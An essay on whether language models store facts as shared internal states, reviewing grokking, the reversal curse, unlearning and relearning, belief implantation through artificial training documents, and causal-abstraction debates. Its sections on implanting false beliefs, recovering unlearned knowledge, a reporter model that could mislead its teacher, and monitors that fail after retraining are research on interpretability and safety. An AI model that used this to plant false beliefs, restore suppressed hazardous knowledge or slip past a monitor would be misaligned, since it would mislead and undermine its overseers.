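
Suppose that two networks answer questions about 50 landmarks in 20 wordings each. One has a separate entry for each of the 1,000 prompts. The other has one state per landmark, which all 20 wordings activate. Evans's and Davies's reasoning suggests that they will behave differently over time:

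| Event | Separate entry for each prompt | One state per landmark |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns about a new landmark from one wording | It can answer that wording | It can answer all 20 |
| One component fails | It loses one answer | It loses all 20 answers about a landmark |
| Training on one wording moves the Eiffel Tower to Lyon | 19 wordings still get "Paris" | All 20 get "Lyon" |

These tests are not conclusive. A machine that answers from the nearest stored prompt would get many new wordings right. Davies's speaker C could lose or revise whole groups of sentences despite storing each one separately. A network with a single state for the tower could also fail the third test if training on one wording changed only the route from that wording to the answer.

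### From a list of sums to a rule

Small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, most clearly show a change from a list of answers to a shared mechanism. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 7 is 4. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a 113-hour clock. The network soon got these sums right but did badly on the others. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

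The final network treats numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers becomes combining two rotations. For a frequency $w$, which is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, it computes

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

and the corresponding sine. It then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. Adding the scores for several frequencies makes the correct answer stand out. The same few frequencies contribute to every sum, so they are causal common factors, whereas a list needs an entry for each pair of numbers.

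This mechanism developed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. A penalty on large weights during training favoured the rotations over thousands of memorised answers, and performance on new sums improved sharply as the network lost those answers. The network answered the training sums correctly both before and after this change. An instrumentalist can describe the improvement on new sums as a new ability, but only a realist account distinguishes the two stages by what caused the correct answers to the training sums.

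Facts about landmarks differ from sums because nobody can use the locations of other landmarks to calculate where the Eiffel Tower is. A network has to store each location, but it can still generalise across different wordings of the same fact.

### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this kind of generalisation by training small language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. To answer correctly, a model had to use what it had learned from the biographies, because its training had included no questions about the people in the test.

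When each person had a single biography, with the details always in the same order, the models predicted the first token of each detail in the biographies with over 99% accuracy but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Larger models and more passes through the same biographies didn't solve the problem. With five biographies per person, in different words and with the sentences in different orders, accuracy on the test questions rose to 96.6%.

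Probes suggest why. When the model had been trained on a single biography of each person, a probe identified a person's employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently attached the employer to the preceding details, as if it had learned that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 and studied at MIT works for Meta. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, a probe could identify all six details almost perfectly from the person's name, before the text had mentioned any of them.

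The model trained on one biography per person resembles the list, because its weights contain the fact but only one sort of text retrieves it. The model trained on varied biographies is closer to having one state per person, which it can use for both biographies and questions. An ability-based account describes both models equally well, since one can recite a text and the other can answer questions. It explains less well why rewording the texts should produce the ability to answer questions.

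Models can also learn to answer questions about people without seeing facts worded in varied ways. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the training from the start, models trained on one biography per person correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the rest. A model can therefore learn a way of storing facts from some examples and apply it to others.

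Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used similar biographies to study when this happens. They tested the model on each person's details using sentence patterns it had never seen with that person's name. The model first learned general statistics, such as which employers were common. Its performance then plateaued for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. It learned facts about individuals only after this plateau.

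During the plateau, the attention layers learned to bring information from a person's name to the place where the model used it. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with attention patterns from a model that had passed this stage, the plateau disappeared. This is good evidence that facts about different people share a recall mechanism. The mechanism is more like the component for the compositional axiom in Evans's theory T2, which is involved in understanding every sentence, than like the component for a single name. Recall from a list of facts could also use such a mechanism, so its existence doesn't establish that each fact has a common cause of its own. Success with unfamiliar sentence patterns is better evidence for that.

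The models also became overconfident about people absent from their training data at the same time as they learned facts about individuals. One would expect this if the shared mechanism also responds to names the model has stored nothing about.

### Facts that work in one direction

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can usually answer both "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" and "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each paraphrased 30 ways with the name and description in the same order.

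| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the models were trained on facts that put the name before the description, prompting them with the description made the right name no more probable than a random one. They could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they had no general difficulty with the logic. Berglund and colleagues also found the problem with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

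This is strong evidence for something like a list, though each entry covers more than a single prompt. One entry can work for many wordings in the same order but for none in the reverse order, as with the facts that ROME inserts.

Later work traces the failure to the order of the training text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) used controlled data to rule out that models merely misunderstand inverse relations such as "parent of" and "child of". When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that the block of weights needed to store the reverse facts stays at zero when the model is trained only on forward facts.

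More recent commercial models do much better with real facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when questions followed the order of the source text, and 74% when they reversed it. Letting the model reason before answering reduced the gap from 9 percentage points to 2. However, facts from Wikipedia may well appear in both orders elsewhere in the training data, so these results don't show that models can now reverse facts they have read in only one order. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are about a year old.

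Reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes that models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. But a model with only the forward fact could also pass this test. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, it could recall where each band on offer first played and pick the one that matches. Reasoning could help in the same way if the model first lists some likely bands. The results are therefore compatible with one shared state, two entries, or a single forward entry plus a good search.

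Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models that had overcome the problem. They used training methods that hide parts of a sentence for the model to fill in, so it sometimes has to predict the first item from the second. These methods raised accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 86.4% for BERT and 45.0% for a Gemma model. When the first item was never hidden, accuracy fell to 0%.

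The activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tested whether the two differed by a constant amount, by subtracting the activations for the reverse from those for the original. In the Gemma model, a linear probe could not distinguish these differences from the differences between unrelated facts. The models therefore seem to have learned the reverse as a separate fact rather than learning to use the original in both directions. The evidence comes only from fairly small models and linear tests, so a non-linear connection remains possible. It still shows why good answers in both directions are weak evidence of a single state.

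### Facts that return after training has removed them

Developers sometimes want a model to forget things, such as how to make a biological weapon. They train it further, a process called unlearning, until it no longer gives the right answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) asked in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* whether the information was gone.

They took sets of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of different historical events, and made a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. The retraining could not supply the answers to the test, so any that the model recovered must have survived in its weights. They measured success by

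$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. This slightly overstates the recovery because the tests were multiple-choice, but most of the information had still survived. If guessing gives 25% and the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 62%, which restores 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

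Deeb and Roger checked the method on a case where they knew where the information was. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers, so the birthdays remained stored there, and used the second half to suppress some of them. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

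Facts can also disappear more thoroughly. When Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by briefly training the whole network further, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, not much better than guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes shallower changes that are easier to undo. Zucchet and colleagues found another kind of loss. Within a few hundred steps of training on new people, their models got much worse at recalling the old people, although their attention patterns barely changed. Apparently, the shared recall mechanism survived while new facts corrupted the stored facts about the old people.

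Some unlearning fails even without retraining. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rewording a question or adding five worked examples could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data almost completely restored the original performance. Researchers disagree about which data best restore forgotten information. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that texts about the same people or things did not restore it when their format differed, and argues that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic. This suggests that retraining often restores the model's way of responding to a certain kind of sentence.

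*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) found the same effect outside language models, in knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and relations as lists of numbers. Forgotten facts returned after an update that contained none of them. The researchers gave the same update to a model that had never learned those facts and compared the results, so they could separate what had survived from what the update made easier to guess.

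In most of Deeb and Roger's tests, unlearning removed the model's ability to answer under ordinary conditions but left most of the information in place. A strict instrumentalist could say that the model stopped knowing the facts and later knew them again, though it didn't relearn them, since nothing in the retraining taught them. It is more natural to say that the model's capacity to answer was temporarily blocked, as paralysis can block a person's capacity to speak. A realist can point to the surviving information, but that information wasn't causing any right answers while the facts were suppressed. The realist should say that the model kept the stored basis of its knowledge but lost the connection to its answers that made this basis knowledge.

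*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares models that behave alike but have different histories. Researchers suppressed a skill in one model, then trained a second, randomly initialised model to imitate its outputs. Anything the first model retained but no longer showed in its outputs should not reach the second. The second model resisted relearning the skill better than the first. A test of present behaviour could miss this difference, which a realist would explain by what remains in the weights. Dennett could count the response to retraining as part of the pattern of behaviour, but he could not tell which pattern each model fits until it was retrained.

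This evidence doesn't show that each fact has a single cause. If retraining on 628 facts restores 157 others, the unlearning probably blocked them all in a similar way, but the facts could still be stored as a list of separate entries.

### How deeply a model accepts a new fact

Davies's third test is whether, when a model changes its answer on one point, its other answers change to match. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a Llama model with 70 billion weights accept 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: giving the model a persuasive prompt, editing its weights directly, and training it on 40,000 artificial documents, including news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim was true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web texts to stop the model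 from mentioning the claim everywhere.

To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without stating it. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on equipment maintenance. To test robustness, they told the model that someone had trained it on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

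| Method | Used the claim in indirect tasks | Kept it when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Direct weight editing | Rarely | Rarely |
| Artificial documents | Usually | Usually, except for the least plausible claims |

Direct editing often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others, which is expected if the consequences have separate causes or if the edit affected only some of the pathways that produce them. Prompting had wide effects, but the model's original belief remained available in its weights. Training on documents came closest to what Davies's account predicts when the consequences share an underlying state. A model trained on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning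 made little difference to the implanted beliefs.

However, the documents described many consequences of each claim, so a model could have learned a large number of them separately. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but reduced their variety, the model answered direct questions about as well but did much worse on indirect ones. As with the biographies, a model had to be trained on a fact in many forms before it could use it widely. A network with one well-connected state for baking temperature should need less varied training. The result is compatible with training that builds such a state and with training that teaches the consequences one by one. An ability-based account fits the result at least as well as either explanation, because generality and robustness come in degrees and Slocum and colleagues measured them mainly by behaviour.

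Slocum and colleagues also used an ordinary truth probe, which usually classified the false claims as true whether they came from the prompt or the documents. Because the prompted model often gave the claims up under pressure, passing this test is poor evidence of a lasting belief. In a harder test on a smaller model, they trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones from the documents, including all those about events after the model's original training. They caution that a probe might detect traces of the artificial documents rather than disbelief.

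The model that had learned an implausible, false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An instrumentalist can say that the model believes the law in one setting and not in the other. A realist can propose the testable hypothesis that training added a new state without removing the old one, and that the task determines which state affects the answer.

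## Whether the evidence picks out one internal description

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model holds both a true and a false law of gravity in separate internal states. To test this, she has to decide which activations count as each state. Quine's worry about rival grammars applies here too, because several descriptions may fit the same weights and activations.

### Testing whether a network runs an algorithm

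Causal abstraction is a formal test of whether a network implements an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) treats an algorithm as a set of variables, each depending on earlier ones. A mapping translates the network's activations into values of these variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network.

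One of their tasks is to look at four items and answer "yes" if both the first pair and the last pair match, or if neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables. $P$ is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't, $Q$ does the same for the last pair, and the answer is "yes" when $P=Q$. Imagine a network with two hidden units whose activations are $u_1=P+Q$ and $u_2=P-Q$:

| Input | $P$ | $Q$ | Activations | Answer |
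|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A B B | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | yes |
| A A B C | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | no |
| A B C C | 0 | 1 | (1, −1) | no |
| A B C D | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | yes |

Neither unit carries $P$ by itself, but a simple mapping recovers both variables:

$$P=\frac{u_1+u_2}{2},\qquad Q=\frac{u_1-u_2}{2}$$

To test the mapping, a researcher runs the network on A A B B, which gives $P=1$ and $Q=1$. She then replaces $P$ with its value for A B C D, which is 0, and translates the new values back into activations, giving (1, −1). The algorithm outputs "no" when $P=0$ and $Q=1$, so the network passes if it also outputs "no" when its activations are (1, −1). The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of many such swaps in which its output matches the algorithm's. In larger networks, researchers train the mapping to make this score as high as possible.

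The test is stricter than probing because $P$ has to affect the answer in the right way. Lindsey and colleagues made a swap of this kind when they replaced "Texas" features with "California" ones and got the answer "Sacramento".

### When the mapping does the work

The mapping in the example is linear, since it only adds, subtracts and scales activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

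1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network already solves the task, so its outputs agree with the algorithm's.

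Because every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a flexible enough mapping can use that pattern to assign $P$ the correct value. When a swap should change the answer, the mapping can supply activations that produce the new one. The mapping is then carrying out the algorithm itself, and the result depends little on the network.

Without some limit on mappings, this would undermine the realist reading by making it pick out the same cases as the instrumentalist one. If a network that works like Davies's reader List meets the five assumptions, some mapping will make it an implementation of the letter-sound rules. Any such network with the right outputs would then also have the right internal states.

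The proof guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, but Sutter and colleagues showed that searching for one can also work in practice. They trained flexible mappings on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and reached over 80% accuracy on the task with the two pairs. They also tried a language task in which a model has to complete a text like "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" with "Anna". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Flexible mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which ranged in size from 31 million to 410 million weights.

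### Rival explanations of a small network

Strange mappings are not the only source of trouble. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the explanations that passed standard tests. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build this from simpler steps, such as

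$$(A \text{ or } B)\text{ and not }(A \text{ and } B)$$

or

$$(A \text{ and not } B)\text{ or }(B \text{ and not } A)$$

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, parts of the network that still gave the right answers after they had removed everything else. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logical steps. On average, about 536 interpretations were consistent with a circuit's activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched them when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

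Larger networks had more explanations from circuits. The median was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one explanation.

These totals overstate the disagreement. Two circuits in different places may both be real, just as a language model may recall a fact by several paths. A circuit that works on its own is sufficient, but the intact network may not rely on it. The perfect match with two algorithms is more troubling, since the swaps were supposed to distinguish them.

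Realists can also take some encouragement from the networks that had to compute several logical functions at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of functions rose from one to four, though not noticeably after that. A language model has far more to do than any of these networks, so it might have fewer explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that full-sized language models may be different, but think somebody needs to show why.

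### A pathway that is normally inactive

Even an intervention along a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that copies a number $x$ to its output by way of three units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad \text{output}=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3$$

The third unit carries the number. The first also varies with $x$, but it does not affect the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

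Now take the direction $v=(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2,\,0)$, which mixes the first two units and leaves out the third. Run the network on 1, and replace the part of its activations along $v$ with the corresponding part from a run on 5:

$$(1,0,1)+\left(\tfrac{5}{\sqrt2}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)v=(3,2,1)$$

The output is $2\cdot 2+1=5$, the same as if the input had been 5. But the third unit still holds 1, and the new output depends on a unit that is never active in normal use. The result therefore does not establish that $v$ is where the network stores the number, though a researcher might conclude that it is.

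Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in GPT-2, on the task with the two names, and their results show ways to detect it. In a layer that earlier work had judged unimportant for this task, changing one direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. The effect dropped to 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. Replacing all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. In contrast, changing a direction in the running total to which all layers add reversed the model's preference, with an effect of 140.7%, which fell only to 127.5% after the same removal.

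They also show that changing activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, the kind ROME makes. An edit can therefore create a new pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing had not found them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions by this definition, and they attribute the practical cases to how the directions were trained and evaluated. The copying network gives them some support. If we rotate the axes so that $v$ is one of them, the activation along $v$ is $x/\sqrt2$ and the output weight on it is $\sqrt2$, so $v$ passes on exactly $x$. The remaining activations are $x\,(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,1)$ and the remaining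 output weights are $(-1,1,1)$. These are perpendicular and contribute nothing to the output, so in this description $v$ is the working path and the rest is idle. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this example.

The way some networks are built gives researchers a reason other than convenience to prefer some descriptions to others. The copying network has no non-linear function, so its three units have no special status. In the MLP layers of a language model, a non-linear function acts on each unit separately, which gives the units a role that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. Makelov and colleagues add that in their real cases, a rotation like this would have to mix activations from different components of the model.

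### An older argument about interpretation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a more general version of the problem famous. Given a consistent set of sentences and enough objects, one can always interpret the words so that every sentence is true of those objects. For example, all the landmark network's correct answers can be true of five numbered pebbles. "The Eiffel Tower", "Sacré Coeur" and "the Brandenburg Gate" name pebbles 1, 2 and 3, "Paris" and "Berlin" name pebbles 4 and 5, and "is in" holds between 1 and 4, 2 and 4, and 3 and 5. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard logic has an interpretation that makes them all true, so adding more sentences doesn't solve the problem as long as the set stays consistent.

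The same problem affects research on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to find out what a model believes even when its outputs don't reveal it. Researchers might train a second model, a reporter, to translate the first model's activations into English, and reward it whenever its answers agree with a human teacher's. If the teacher wrongly believes that a diamond is still in a vault, the reporter could learn to use the word "diamond" for the first model's representation of something else that is still there. "The diamond is in the vault" would then be true in the reporter's sense but useless to the teacher. More questions would expose a crude redefinition like this, but not necessarily a reporter that had learned to work out new definitions for each answer.

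Causal abstraction offers a partial reply to Putnam, because it requires changes to have the right effects as well as sentences to be true. This rules out the pebbles, because moving one has no effect on any answer. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that adding the requirement about effects is not enough to pick out one internal description if the mapping is unrestricted.

### Which mappings to allow

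The most common restriction is to linear mappings, which does separate trained networks from random ones. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested on the task with the two names, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own ability. Their most flexible mapping was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. They are inclined to conclude that the model encodes the order of the names linearly, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a linear mapping may do part of the computation itself.

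Linearity is partly a fact about networks and partly just the kind of mapping that people find easy to handle. The next layer's weighted sums can pick up linearly encoded information in a single step, but a stack of layers can compute much more. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the network that learned clock arithmetic represents numbers as angles. A linear mapping can find the plane in which such a circle lies but can't read off the angle.

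A better restriction would allow only the computations that the network's own later layers perform on the activations. This would be harder to apply, because researchers would first have to understand those layers. But it would exclude the flexible mappings for the right reason, which is that the network has nothing corresponding to them.

A general preference for simple explanations is harder to defend. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation because it has one more node than its rival. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation.

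Testing mappings on new cases seems more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on sentences with names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. It had apparently learned something about particular names instead of finding a variable for their order. The choice of new cases matters, because the flexible mappings had already passed a test on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network, a control much like giving probes random labels. If the search succeeds there, the success comes from the mapping, because the network has learned nothing.

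This restriction has little to do with convenience, since researchers can't choose how the network will respond to an unfamiliar name. But it can't distinguish between two descriptions that agree about every input and every swap, because they will also agree about new inputs and swaps.

A realist can also accept several descriptions at once. One of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tested checks the first pair and then does everything else in a single step. If a network has separate variables for both pairs, this algorithm also describes it correctly but leaves out $Q$. Likewise, a network that goes from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris also goes from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. In both cases, the less detailed description is compatible with the more detailed one, and both are true rather than merely convenient.

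The two formulas for "exclusive or" conflict because they give different intermediate steps at the same level of detail. Méloux and colleagues deliberately fixed the level of detail to find such conflicts. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different basic quantities but give identical predictions. Physicists can perhaps accept both. But if two descriptions of a network differ on which step actually occurs, calling both true abandons the realist's claim about what happens inside the network.

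### Judging methods by their usefulness

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for judging interpretability methods by how useful they are on practical problems, rather than by how close they bring us to a full account of a network. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar option, in which an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so it doesn't matter that thousands of others would do as well. They read part of Wu and colleagues' reply as taking this position, on which the directions the disputed method finds are still good for prediction and control even if they use a normally inactive pathway.

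This is close to the instrumentalist reading, and it's a sensible way to choose between methods. But usefulness depends on the task. An engineer could monitor the copying network by reading the direction $v$, and on ordinary inputs she would always get the right number. If further training then changed the weight leading into the third unit, the output would change but her monitor's reading would not, because $v$ doesn't include that unit. If she wants a monitor that still works after such changes, she has a practical reason to ask which path the network normally uses.

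### Explanations to be extracted

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the realist ambition. They hold that a trained network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and that researchers' job is to extract it. They call the ideal version the "ur-explanation", which describes the computations over learned representations that lead from input to output. In their sense, a researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the network's activations at every layer, not just its outputs.

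Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt another of Putnam's arguments, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They first argue that networks predict new cases so well that their representations probably correspond to things in the world. They then argue that if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations meet Harding's conditions for representation, the explanation probably comes close to the ur-explanation. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique.

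The no-miracles argument gives a good reason to think that a very successful explanation is at least partly right, but not that only one explanation can succeed. In Méloux and colleagues' networks, a great many incompatible explanations matched the activations. The results on random networks weaken the argument further, because there the success came from the mapping and did not require the explanation to be true.

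One complete and correct account of how a network gets from a given input to its output is the record of every multiplication and addition. Anyone who shortens this record has to decide what to leave out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who point out that the full record is neither concise nor illuminating, accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and purposes of the people who want it. A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, for example, has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. Explanations that rest on different assumptions can still be true, just as a street map and a drainage map of the same city can both be accurate.

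A realist about what a model knows does not need a unique explanation of the network. They need to answer a narrower question, such as whether some component that the model's later layers use contributes to all its answers about where the Eiffel Tower is. Explanations that disagree about much else could still agree about that. Méloux and colleagues counted how many explanations fit each network, but not how often those explanations agreed about which answers share a cause.
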